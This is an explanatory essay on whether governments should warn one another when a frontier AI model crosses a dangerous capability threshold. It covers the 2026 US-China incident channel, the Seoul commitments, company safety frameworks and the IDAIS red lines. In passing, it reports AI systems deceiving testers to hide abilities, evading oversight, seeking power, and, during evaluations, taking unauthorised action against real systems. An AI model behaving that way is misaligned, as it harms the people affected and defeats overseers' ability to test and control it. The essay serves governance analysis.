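# Should states warn each other when an AI model crosses a danger threshold?

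## What it means to warn another state about an AI capability

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, usually before release. Suppose a test shows that a new model can plan and carry out an attack on a power grid's control software without human guidance. The model hasn't attacked anything. It runs only on the company's servers, and perhaps a few dozen employees know the result. The company tells its government, and officials have to decide whom else to tell. They could keep the result to themselves, pass it to a few allies, or warn every state whose grid uses similar software, including a rival that is training similar models.

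Whether and when governments should give such warnings is unsettled. The question became practical in September 2026, when the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents but did not say publicly what either side would have to report through it.

### The basic terms

The model in the example is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones in existence. The company ran a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help build a biological weapon or break into a power grid. The result is a capability finding, which describes what the model can do, whether or not it has done it outside testing.

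An incident is an event in the world in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. A model breaking a simulated power grid in a company's laboratory is a capability finding rather than an incident. It would be an incident if the model got out of the test environment and into a real utility's network, even if engineers stopped it before it caused a blackout. Much of the argument about warnings between states depends on this distinction, because a promise to report incidents does not, on its face, oblige anyone to report a finding.

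A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or government must act. Developers set most of these thresholds themselves, as a group of them promised to do at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Each developer's policy determines what it must do when a model reaches the threshold, which might be to add safeguards or hold back the release. A red line is something that no AI system should do or be able to do, under a rule meant to hold for every country. Scientists from China and the West who meet as the International Dialogues on AI Safety have proposed several red lines, along with early-warning thresholds, which are capability levels set below a red line to show that a model may be approaching it. A model can therefore pass its developer's threshold and still be well short of any red line.

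"Warning" also needs defining, since information about a model can reach a foreign government in several ways. A notification is a message that one government sends to another under an agreed procedure. Both sides know who sends it and who receives it, and ideally they have decided beforehand which kinds of events require one.

Warning another state differs from publishing information and from sharing intelligence. A company that describes its model's hacking ability in a public report makes the information available to criminals as well as foreign officials, and no government has vouched for it or offered to answer questions. Intelligence sharing runs between governments, usually in secret and often about a third country. The sender decides each time what to pass on, and sharing one item creates no duty to share the next.

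A developer may also report to its home government, meaning the government of the country where it is headquartered. A law or contract may require this report, and without it the government may have nothing to notify other states about. But the report is a domestic matter, and even a complete one does not warn any other state.

### Surprise and thresholds are separate triggers

People who want warnings before harm occurs have two kinds of trigger in mind. One is a capability jump, which is a gain in ability larger than expected from a stated baseline, such as the trend across earlier models or a forecast the developer wrote down before training. The other is when a model crosses a capability threshold. Either can happen without the other, though a big enough jump will often carry a model over a threshold.

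A model's capabilities can jump unexpectedly without crossing a danger threshold. For example, a developer whose last four models solved 10, 14, 18 and 22 percent of a set of hacking exercises might expect about 26 percent from the next one, but find that it solves 60 percent. The developer's threshold is the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, and the model fails every time testers ask it to do that. It has not reached any level that anyone named in advance. Officials might still reasonably worry, because after a forecast that bad, nobody can say with much confidence how far away the threshold is.

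A model can also cross a threshold without a sudden jump in capability. Another developer might set its threshold at a model that gives a person with ordinary laboratory training substantial help in making a known pathogen. If scores on the relevant tests have risen steadily for two years, and the developer's staff correctly predicted that the spring model would reach the threshold, a rule that covers only unexpected gains would not apply. Yet this model may well be more dangerous than the one that surprised its makers.

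The two triggers also require different preparation. For jumps, governments would have to agree on a baseline, and somebody would have to record the forecast before seeing the result. For thresholds, governments would have to agree on a level of ability and a test to measure it.

### The US-China incident channel

The closest thing to a notification procedure between AI rivals is the channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the proposal public on the 20th, after talks in New York with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. Bessent described a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, Associated Press). His stated reason was that the world's two leading AI powers should be more transparent with each other, as he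 thought countries should be in any cross-border activity.

China's state news agency, Xinhua, described the same meeting more vaguely. Its *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive, and Sedensky found no specifics about AI in it. The next day, Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reported that the talks had not covered export controls on chips and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. The experts Lim and Kok (2026) consulted for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, with mistrust as the main obstacle.

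Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* (2026) reported that US and Chinese economic officials in New York had discussed sharing information on AI risks and "providing early warnings of potential threats". Potential threats are a broader category than incidents and could include a dangerous test result, before any harm occurs. The text the two governments published does not include that wording.

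The United States and China published their texts within a day of each other, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The White House released its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reproduced its passage on AI next to the Chinese one. In three sentences, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, a next exchange "by November 2026", and an agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence in general, though most other writing uses it for a system far more capable than people.

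The Chinese text, released on 26 September, is the seventh item in a list of eight, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) carries in full. It matches the American passage almost clause for clause, with small differences. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had said both countries agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The Chinese text also places the next exchange "in" November, while the American text says "by" November. Finally, it says the two sides "agree on the establishment" of a dialogue that the White House described as already established.

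More importantly, in both texts the governments agreed to set up a channel, but neither government promised to send anything through it. Five days earlier, Bessent had used the word "notification", which at least implies that one side would inform the other. A communication channel could be used for notifications, or only for questions and denials after something has gone wrong.

The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), another Associated Press report, treated the memorandum as separate from the AI channel and called the Chinese statement "light on details".

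Two days later a foreign reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the new mechanism meant a change of position. The reporter said that China had favoured broad, multilateral rules on AI, and that this looked more like the American preference for something limited to safety and to warnings between particular parties. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that the United Nations should remain the main forum and that China was willing to keep talking with the United States through the AI dialogue and other channels, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language report, *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). Xinhua's Japanese-language report, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), has a fuller version of the reply, in which Guo connected the dialogue to stable relations between the two countries but did not address the incident channel.

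The US government still seemed to be working out what it wanted. On 3 October, a week after both governments had announced the agreement, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) described the system as something Washington had yet to propose.

Bessent gave a fuller description on 10 November, at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said that the dialogue had begun, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported, but the channel had not yet started. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) summarised his plan as a channel for rapid warnings about serious AI incidents, alongside talks on how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence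 Incidents* (2026) added that the channel would cover serious incidents involving each country's own models, and that the governments planned to exchange best practices for evaluation and testing.

Bessent put testing on the agenda of the scheduled dialogue and reserved the rapid channel for incidents. That division is probably the most informative thing he said. Exchanging best practices also means telling the other side how to run a test, which is very different from sharing a particular model's results.

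Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to establish minimum guardrails. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence, but he did not define the term.

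Bessent made the most specific claim the day after, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human taking part. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report of his remarks. In the same interview, he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and he defended the limits the Commerce Department had imposed that week on China's access to chips. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the human-control agreement would work.

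The Shenzhen meeting seems to have added nothing public on warning a rival about a test result, which is a separate subject from human control of weapons. The incident channel does not appear in Xinhua's account of the meeting or in Bessent's remarks as reported by AsiaOne. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The published terms give little detail. The only trigger the governments have named is "incidents", which neither text defines, though Bessent has narrowed it in spoken remarks to serious incidents that could affect national security. Berkowitz observed in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other, and the November descriptions clarify little of this. Nobody has said whether a near miss counts. On an ordinary reading, a capability finding is not an incident, however alarming, so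 neither a jump in capability nor a threshold crossing would trigger a warning.

The September texts also don't name an operator for the channel. Bessent and He negotiated it as part of economic talks, which might point to the Treasury on the American side, but no office in either country has publicly taken responsibility for sending or answering messages. The only date in either text is that of the November exchange. Neither sets an opening date for the channel or a limit on how long a government may wait after an incident before using it.

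### Three positions

There are three main positions on what a warning channel between states should carry. Some people think a government should notify other states, including rivals, as soon as a model built on its territory makes an unexpected jump in capability or crosses a named threshold. Others would limit notification to real-world events, citing the record of older hotlines and detailed proposals for how an incident channel should work. A third group thinks a government should share capability findings with allies but withhold them from rivals, to protect its race position, meaning how far the state or its developers are ahead of or behind rivals in AI. These groups disagree partly on practical questions: whether anyone can define an unexpected gain before it happens, whether the home government would hear of it in time, and whether foreign evaluators could find the capability themselves.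 Past cases in which states had new weapons to declare to rivals or hide are also relevant. The hardest disagreement is about how a rival would respond to the warning. It might speed up its own programme. If the warning concerned automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help, the rival might even consider a preventive attack, using force or sabotage to stop the other side from becoming stronger later.

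## What the Seoul commitments say when a model crosses a threshold

The US and Chinese governments have described their channel as being for incidents. The best-known promises about what happens earlier, when a model crosses a danger threshold in testing, come from companies. On 21 May 2024, the first day of an AI summit in Seoul, 16 developers signed voluntary pledges, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and one Chinese company, Zhipu. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out the pledges in eight numbered paragraphs. Each developer promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it handles severe risks, before the next summit in France in early 2025. Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI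 models.

None of these companies promised to warn a foreign government about anything. Even their promise to tell their own governments is loose.

### What counts as a breach

In paragraph II, each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It also agreed to assess whether a model has breached them and to monitor how close it is to a breach. Under paragraph IV, a company whose model reaches a threshold may continue developing and deploying it only if "residual risks would stay below the thresholds". If safeguards cannot keep the risks that low, the company must not develop or deploy the model.

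Residual risk is what remains after the company has added its safeguards. A model's raw ability can therefore rise sharply without any breach.

Suppose a developer sets its threshold for intolerable risk at a model that makes a mass-casualty biological attack substantially more likely. Its previous model answered 15 percent of a set of hard questions about growing and handling pathogens, and the new one answers 70 percent. Before release, the developer adds a filter that blocks such questions, lets only vetted laboratories use the unfiltered version, and tightens security around the model's parameters. Outside testers spend a month trying to get past the filter and fail. The developer concludes that an attack is hardly more likely than before, so it has stayed within its threshold and can release the model.

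Six months later, someone publishes a reliable way around the filter. The risk is now above the threshold, even though the model is no more capable than it was at release, so the developer has to repair the filter or withdraw the model.

A foreign health ministry would probably have wanted to hear about the jump from 15 to 70 percent, because developers in its own country might be a few months from the same result, with weaker filters or none. But the promise in paragraph IV to stop or fix the problem applies only once the filter fails.

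Companies also have a lot of freedom in defining a threshold, which they can base on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or where people will use the model. If the developer in the example had set its threshold at "can answer most of these questions", the new model would have crossed it on the day of the test. So two companies with identical models and test results could truthfully report different things.

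In practice, the large developers mostly treat a capability threshold as the point where they must add safeguards, and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That judgement can depend on what competitors do. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company count a release as adding little risk if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public. A careless release by a rival, foreign or domestic, could therefore make it easier for Google to conclude that the risk from its own model is acceptable.

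### Who hears about it

In paragraph VII, companies promised to be open with the public about how they carry out the other commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They should still share the withheld details with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". The pledge defines a company's home government as that of the country where it is headquartered. In paragraph VIII, companies agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models' risks, so a company could comply by explaining that no government takes part.

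The pledge does not define "trusted actors". Home governments are only an example, so a company may choose others. An American developer could send an alarming result to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. It could also choose not to without breaking the pledge. The wording would in principle let it send the result to a Chinese institute too, though it is hard to imagine an American company calling one "trusted" without the US government's approval.

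The pledge also sets no deadline. A company that told its home government four months after the test could argue that disclosure only became appropriate then. Only companies signed, so a home government that receives a finding has no duty under the pledge to pass it on.

### What the governments promised

Governments had a chance to fill this gap the next day. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 states and a representative of the European Union recognised that some AI capabilities could pose severe risks. These capabilities included giving meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or self-copying without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify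 the thresholds at which such risks become severe without safeguards, with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the French summit.

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says that countries agreed for the first time at the Seoul summit to develop shared risk thresholds. Chinese officials attended in person and joined the discussion on safety, but China did not sign. Even if the plan had succeeded, the United States would not have shared a threshold with China, its main rival.

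The ministers did not discuss notifying each other when a model crossed a threshold. They planned to share best practices and testing datasets through their AI safety institutes, but did not mention sharing results for particular models. Ten states and the EU went a little further in a separate statement, aiming to exchange information on safety tests, according to the newsletter report *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*. China was not part of that group. In their declaration from the same summit, published by the UK government, leaders only "note" the companies' commitments, a verb diplomats use when they do not want to take on an obligation.

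The French summit took place in February 2025 without producing shared thresholds, and governments do not appear to have agreed on any since. Companies still write their own, and the differences are large. Automated AI research is a good example, because three American developers all have a threshold for it:

- In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation and looks likely to accelerate further.
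- In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the highest level is a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.
- Google DeepMind has one level for AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no number attached, and a higher one for models that can do the work of any Google team working on AI capabilities at roughly the same cost.

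A company whose research had sped up two and a half times because of AI could be over Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's highest one. If a government promised to warn others "when a developer's threshold is crossed", whether it had to send a warning would depend on which company had built the model.

### The notification clauses in company frameworks

Google makes the clearest promise to tell a government. The promise is in its current framework, version 3.1 of April 2026, and applies when a model reaches a "critical capability level", Google's term for its main capability thresholds. If the company judges that such a model poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it will "aim to share" relevant information with "appropriate government authorities" where this would make frontier AI safer. The information may include test results and plans for safeguards.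 Google DeepMind (2025) announced a nearly identical clause in February 2025, and the company has kept it through two revisions.

A model that reaches a critical level with good safeguards around it would not trigger Google's clause on telling governments, however surprising its abilities. The clause sets no deadline and names no country. Google has its headquarters in California and DeepMind is based in London, so "appropriate" could mean the American government, the British one or both. Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the critical levels, to catch a model that might reach one before the next full assessment. These resemble the early-warning thresholds that scientists have proposed for states, but crossing one leads to an internal response plan, and Google does not promise to tell a government.

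Anthropic's policy used to include a firmer clause. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, quoted it in a November 2025 comparison. The clause said Anthropic would notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level. It set no deadline, but it applied whether or not Anthropic had already put those protections in place. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, does not include the clause. Anthropic probably removed it in the complete rewrite of February 2026, since the changelog entries for later versions do not mention it.

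The same rewrite weakened a more basic promise. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes that it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead. The new policy does not fit easily with paragraph IV, although the Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approaches if they publicly explained why.

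Anthropic now relies mostly on publication instead of the old clause. It publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it determines that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it will publish an analysis within 30 days. This commitment covers risks from automated research and from models that might sabotage their developers' work. It may be more useful to a foreign government than the old promise to tell Washington, because it has a time limit and anyone can read the result. But Anthropic may redact the risk reports, including to comply with export controls and national security restrictions.

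OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, mentions consulting "appropriate US government actors" on safeguards if a model could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The Future of Life Institute found no commitment by OpenAI to notify a government when a model crosses a red line. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It includes reports to "appropriate authorities" within required deadlines, but the trigger is a legally reportable incident. It also names the European Commission as one of the bodies whose feedback OpenAI may use in assessing risks. This is the only mention of a specific foreign authority in the three American companies' current frameworks, and it isn't a promise to warn anyone.

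On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and said it would test the model with "relevant government agencies", which it did not name. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described further steps, including a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and said the company would revise the *Preparedness Framework*.

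Foreign governments could read about Astra as soon as anyone else, and few diplomatic procedures would deliver a message within a day, so speed was hardly the problem. But they learned only that a model might be able to break into many hardened systems. The announcement did not identify the vulnerable systems or their flaws. A foreign grid operator would need those details to defend itself, but nobody could safely publish them.

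Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, had not published a safety framework when METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed the signatories in December 2025. Neither had MiniMax or 01.AI, the two Chinese companies that joined later. Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it had points of contact with "relevant government agencies" and a 24-hour communication protocol for particular risks, such as biology and cybersecurity. It didn't name the agencies, which are presumably Chinese, or explain what would prompt a call. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent never signed the Seoul pledge, but they signed a domestic one, the China AI Industry Alliance (2024) commitments, which cover risk management teams, rigorous testing and greater transparency.

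### Should the pledge have covered foreign governments?

It was reasonable for the commitments to leave out warnings between states, because companies can't bind states and a voluntary pledge by 16 companies was never going to create a diplomatic procedure. Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report on AI safety, said when the companies signed that other regulatory measures would have to accompany the pledge, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

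Secrecy law is another obstacle. Export controls can restrict the technical information a company sends abroad, and findings about nuclear weapons may be classified. An employee who told a foreign ministry about such a finding might be committing a crime. Even where sharing the finding was legal, most governments would not want a private company deciding which of their rivals to alert.

This explains the companies' omission better than the ministers'. The ministers met a day later, could speak for states, and had severe risks and thresholds on their agenda. They could at least have agreed to tell one another when a model in their jurisdiction crossed a threshold, but they did not. Secrecy law also restricts what a message contains more than whether it can be sent. OpenAI publicly said that Astra might have reached its Critical level and did not publish any attack methods.

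The companies could also have gone further by promising to tell their home governments about a crossing within a fixed number of days, whether or not safeguards were in place, and leaving officials to decide whether to warn other states. Anthropic's 30-day limit suggests that a developer can accept a deadline. Laws now impose some reporting duties of this kind.

In paragraph II, the companies accepted that their thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party. If the US and Chinese governments agreed on a common capability threshold, the signatory companies from both countries would already have promised to align their own thresholds with it. The two governments would still have to decide whether to tell each other when a model crossed it.

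## The case for warning other states before harm occurs

Neither the companies nor the ministers in Seoul promised to warn foreign governments about a dangerous model before it does damage. People who think states should make that promise fear harms that spread quickly across borders and can't be called back once released. An engineered virus can cross a border in a day, and a self-spreading cyberattack can do so in seconds.

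Suppose a test in March shows that a new model can guide someone with little training through making a dangerous pathogen. In June a criminal group steals the model, and in September the first patients appear. If states warn each other only about harm, other countries hear in September, whereas a warning about the test result would give them six months to screen orders for synthetic DNA more strictly, test domestic models for the same ability and stock up on treatments. The theft might never happen, and the preparations would then have been unnecessary, but on this view they are still worth making.

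Experts debated what AI companies owe regulators at a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law, which brought together 36 people from 12 countries in London in December 2025. According to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, one camp wanted companies to plan for plausible incidents before deployment, because some harms cannot be undone and can quickly cascade. The other camp replied that such requirements are burdensome and speculative, and that politicians who impose them struggle to defend them against accusations of overreach. The first camp's reasoning applies at least as well between states, since a foreign government usually knows less than a domestic one.

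Developers in the United States and China build most of the strongest AI models, but the risks spread everywhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union. Their prohibitions address what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so enforcement has to wait for harm. Outside the EU, none of the 20 legally requires developers to evaluate their models. A government in Nairobi or Brasília therefore has few ways to learn about a test result in California or Beijing unless someone tells it.

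The time between a finding and harm can also be very short. In July 2026, as Schwab and colleagues note, Britain's AI Security Institute and two developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted 19 such events in ten evaluation runs.

An early warning only helps if the recipient can act on it. A country that hears about a model's hacking ability can patch software, and one that hears about a biological ability can watch its laboratories and suppliers. It's much less clear what a country should do if it learns that a rival has automated AI research, other than try to catch up.

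### What the scientists proposed in Beijing

The texts most often cited for this position come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the meetings of Chinese and Western scientists. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award in computer science, attended the second meeting in Beijing in March 2024, according to the organisers' *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

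IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines, some of which prohibit an ability and others an act. The difference matters for early warning because testers can find an ability in a laboratory, but they can detect an act only after it has happened.

| Red line | What no AI system should do or be able to do | Ability or act? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | Ability |
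| Power seeking | Act to increase its own power and influence unduly | Act |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties on biological and chemical weapons | Some of each |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm | Ability |
| Deception | Be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines | Ability |

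It is hard to define when a model crosses a danger threshold for weapons. An unreleased model may be able to explain how to make a nerve agent, but it has arguably not increased anyone's ability to make one until outsiders can use it. A government that did not want to warn other states could therefore say that the model had not crossed the threshold.

The line on replication and improvement has an exception for human approval, so a company that deliberately sets its models to work on building their successors does not cross it, however fast the work goes. A model that had crossed the deception line could hide its abilities from the tests meant to reveal them, which would make it harder to tell whether it had crossed any of the other lines.

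The red line on cyberattacks is the easiest to apply to a real case. On a plain reading, a model at OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity would cross it. OpenAI's August 2026 announcement about Astra therefore meant that the model might have crossed a line that scientists had drawn more than two years earlier.

Under the Beijing statement, the US government would have learned of such a model through domestic registration. The statement calls for each country to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, so that governments can see the most advanced AI within their own borders and stop its spread if necessary. It also calls for access to global markets to depend on whether a country's rules pass an international audit. But it doesn't call for a government that finds a dangerous model to tell anyone abroad. The scientists also wanted working tests for every red line before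 there was a meaningful risk that a model would cross it. For cyberattacks, that risk seems to have arrived before there was an internationally agreed test.

### Early-warning thresholds in the Venice statement

The next meeting, in Venice in September 2024, was about how to enforce the Beijing lines. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), justifies the proposals on the grounds that serious risks could emerge "rapidly and unexpectedly".

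IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for emergency preparedness agreements between states. Under these agreements, national AI safety authorities would commit to model registration, disclosure, incident reporting, contingency plans and tripwires. The statement does not define a tripwire, but the word usually means a condition set in advance that triggers an agreed response. A new international body would bring the authorities together and ensure each state adopted a minimum set of measures.

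The early-warning thresholds appear in a different part of the statement, on what developers must prove. A model below the threshold needs only limited testing. Once a model crosses it, the developer has to submit a safety case, a detailed quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that the system is safe. The state could also forbid further training or deployment until independent experts had approved the safety case. All of this takes place between a developer and its own government.

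No clause in the statement expressly requires one state to notify another when a model passes an early-warning threshold, although a few passages come close. The safety authorities would commit to "disclosures", but the statement does not name a recipient. They would also draw up a global contingency plan for severe incidents and catastrophic risks, and crossing a threshold might count as such a risk. In the most suggestive passage, on verification research, the scientists hoped for methods that would let states check one another's claims, including "declarations of significant training runs". They evidently expected states to declare something to each other. But a declaration that a company is training a very large model does not reveal what the model can do, which is unknown until the model has been tested.

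Perhaps the scientists assumed that the new international body would pass on news of a crossing. The statement from the fourth meeting, held in Shanghai in July 2025, came closer to making this explicit. It proposed a coordinating body through which safety authorities would share information about risks and standardise their tests. It also called for verifiable red lines that account for both what systems can do and what they tend to do. Authorities could use such a body to warn each other about a particular model, but the statement did not set a trigger or a deadline for doing so.

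### What a duty to warn would have to add

The missing clause might require a state's safety authority to warn the other parties within 72 hours of concluding that a model built in the state's territory has passed an early-warning threshold. The authority would tell them which threshold the model passed, how the testers know, and what protective steps they advise. Writing even this short clause requires several decisions that the IDAIS statements leave open.

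States would need to decide whether safeguards cancel the duty to warn, as they cancel the duty to stop under the Seoul pledge. The duty to warn would work better if it depended only on what the model can do, because one developer's filter does not protect anyone from another developer's model with the same ability.

Somebody also has to decide whether the model has passed the threshold. Developers have an interest in concluding that it hasn't, so a public authority would probably have to make the decision, and it would need the test results. The registration and disclosure described in the Venice statement could provide them. In that sense, the statement sets out only the domestic half of an international warning system.

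The hardest thing to settle is probably what to include in a warning. If a model can break into industrial control software, the state giving the warning could name the type of equipment at risk and arrange for manufacturers to distribute fixes, without describing how the attack works. If the dangerous ability is biological, it may be hard to say anything useful about the danger without also pointing to the method. The states would also need rules on secrecy and a way for the recipient to ask questions and check that the warning was not a bluff.

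A clause of this kind covers thresholds only, and would not apply to an unexpected jump that stopped short of one.

### Who has taken up the idea

The largest campaign for red lines is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, along with Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Zhipu signed as a company.

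The call asks governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, they have not done so. The campaign does not endorse particular lines, but it gives examples for both uses of AI and behaviours of AI systems. Two of its four examples of behaviours, on cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, would prohibit the release or deployment of dangerous systems. A model that had not been released or deployed would cross neither line, so a warning tied to them would come only after that point. The other two, on self-replication and on systems that nobody can shut down, also apply to development and could trigger a warning earlier.

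The World Economic Forum (2025) also took up the Beijing idea and described the lines as limits on behaviour, such as breaking into computer systems. As the idea has spread, some of the lines have moved from what a model can do towards what it does. This makes them less useful for early warning, because once a model has broken into a computer system outside a test, an incident has already happened.

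A second closed session at the Athens Roundtable, on red lines, involved 76 experts from 16 countries, including some from AI safety institutes and frontier developers. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that they discussed automatic restrictions that would take effect when models reached certain capability milestones, "yet to be defined", before anyone lost control of a system. The parallel session on incidents recommended secure channels between countries for incidents that affect several of them. It also recommended mandatory reporting of severe incidents, but only voluntary channels for near misses and early warning signals. A capability finding would presumably go through the voluntary channels. The Future Society stresses that these recommendations do not represent a consensus. Still, although the participants had gathered to discuss how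 to prevent serious incidents, compulsory warnings before harm are not among the ideas that won notable support.

Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, makes the clearest link between crossing a danger threshold and warning other states. It wants states to draft agreements now and keep them ready for a crisis, much as American officials had a draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Breaching a red line that states had agreed in advance would then activate parts of the plan. For example, a breach of a red line on AI-designed biological weapons could activate threat reporting. The institute also recommends emergency back-channels between decision-makers, like the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington. However, its plans are mainly for a crisis that has already begun, and it does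 not say whether a laboratory result alone would count as a breach.

### What experts think should happen after a crossing

The best data on expert opinion comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025), a joint project of GovAI, the University of Oxford and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Of the 379 experts invited in September and October 2024, most of them from the OECD's network, 166 took part. They rated 98 statements on a scale from –2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

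The surveyed experts strongly favoured telling the authorities. Notifying the government when a model crosses a red line scored 1.26 on average, and notifying an independent public body, such as an AI safety institute, scored 1.35. For a capability threshold, the averages were 1.04 and 1.16. In the survey, a red line meant an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, while a capability threshold meant a combination of ability and safeguards. The higher scores for red lines therefore suggest that many experts want authorities to hear about an ability even when the developer has it under control.

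Respondents from companies were less supportive of notifying a public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, averaging 0.5 against 1.33 for everyone else. Public disclosure of crossings, which would also inform foreign governments, scored only 0.81 across all respondents.

None of the 98 statements covered whether a government should tell other governments. The experts agreed that thresholds should be internationally harmonised (1.14), which would make a warning easier to understand but wouldn't oblige anyone to send it. The results call for some caution because only about 115 people answered the questions on notification, and nearly half of those who gave a location lived in the United States or Britain. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that a survey about thresholds may have implied that thresholds are a good idea. Experts seem to support the domestic part of a warning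 system, but nobody seems to have properly asked them about warning other governments.

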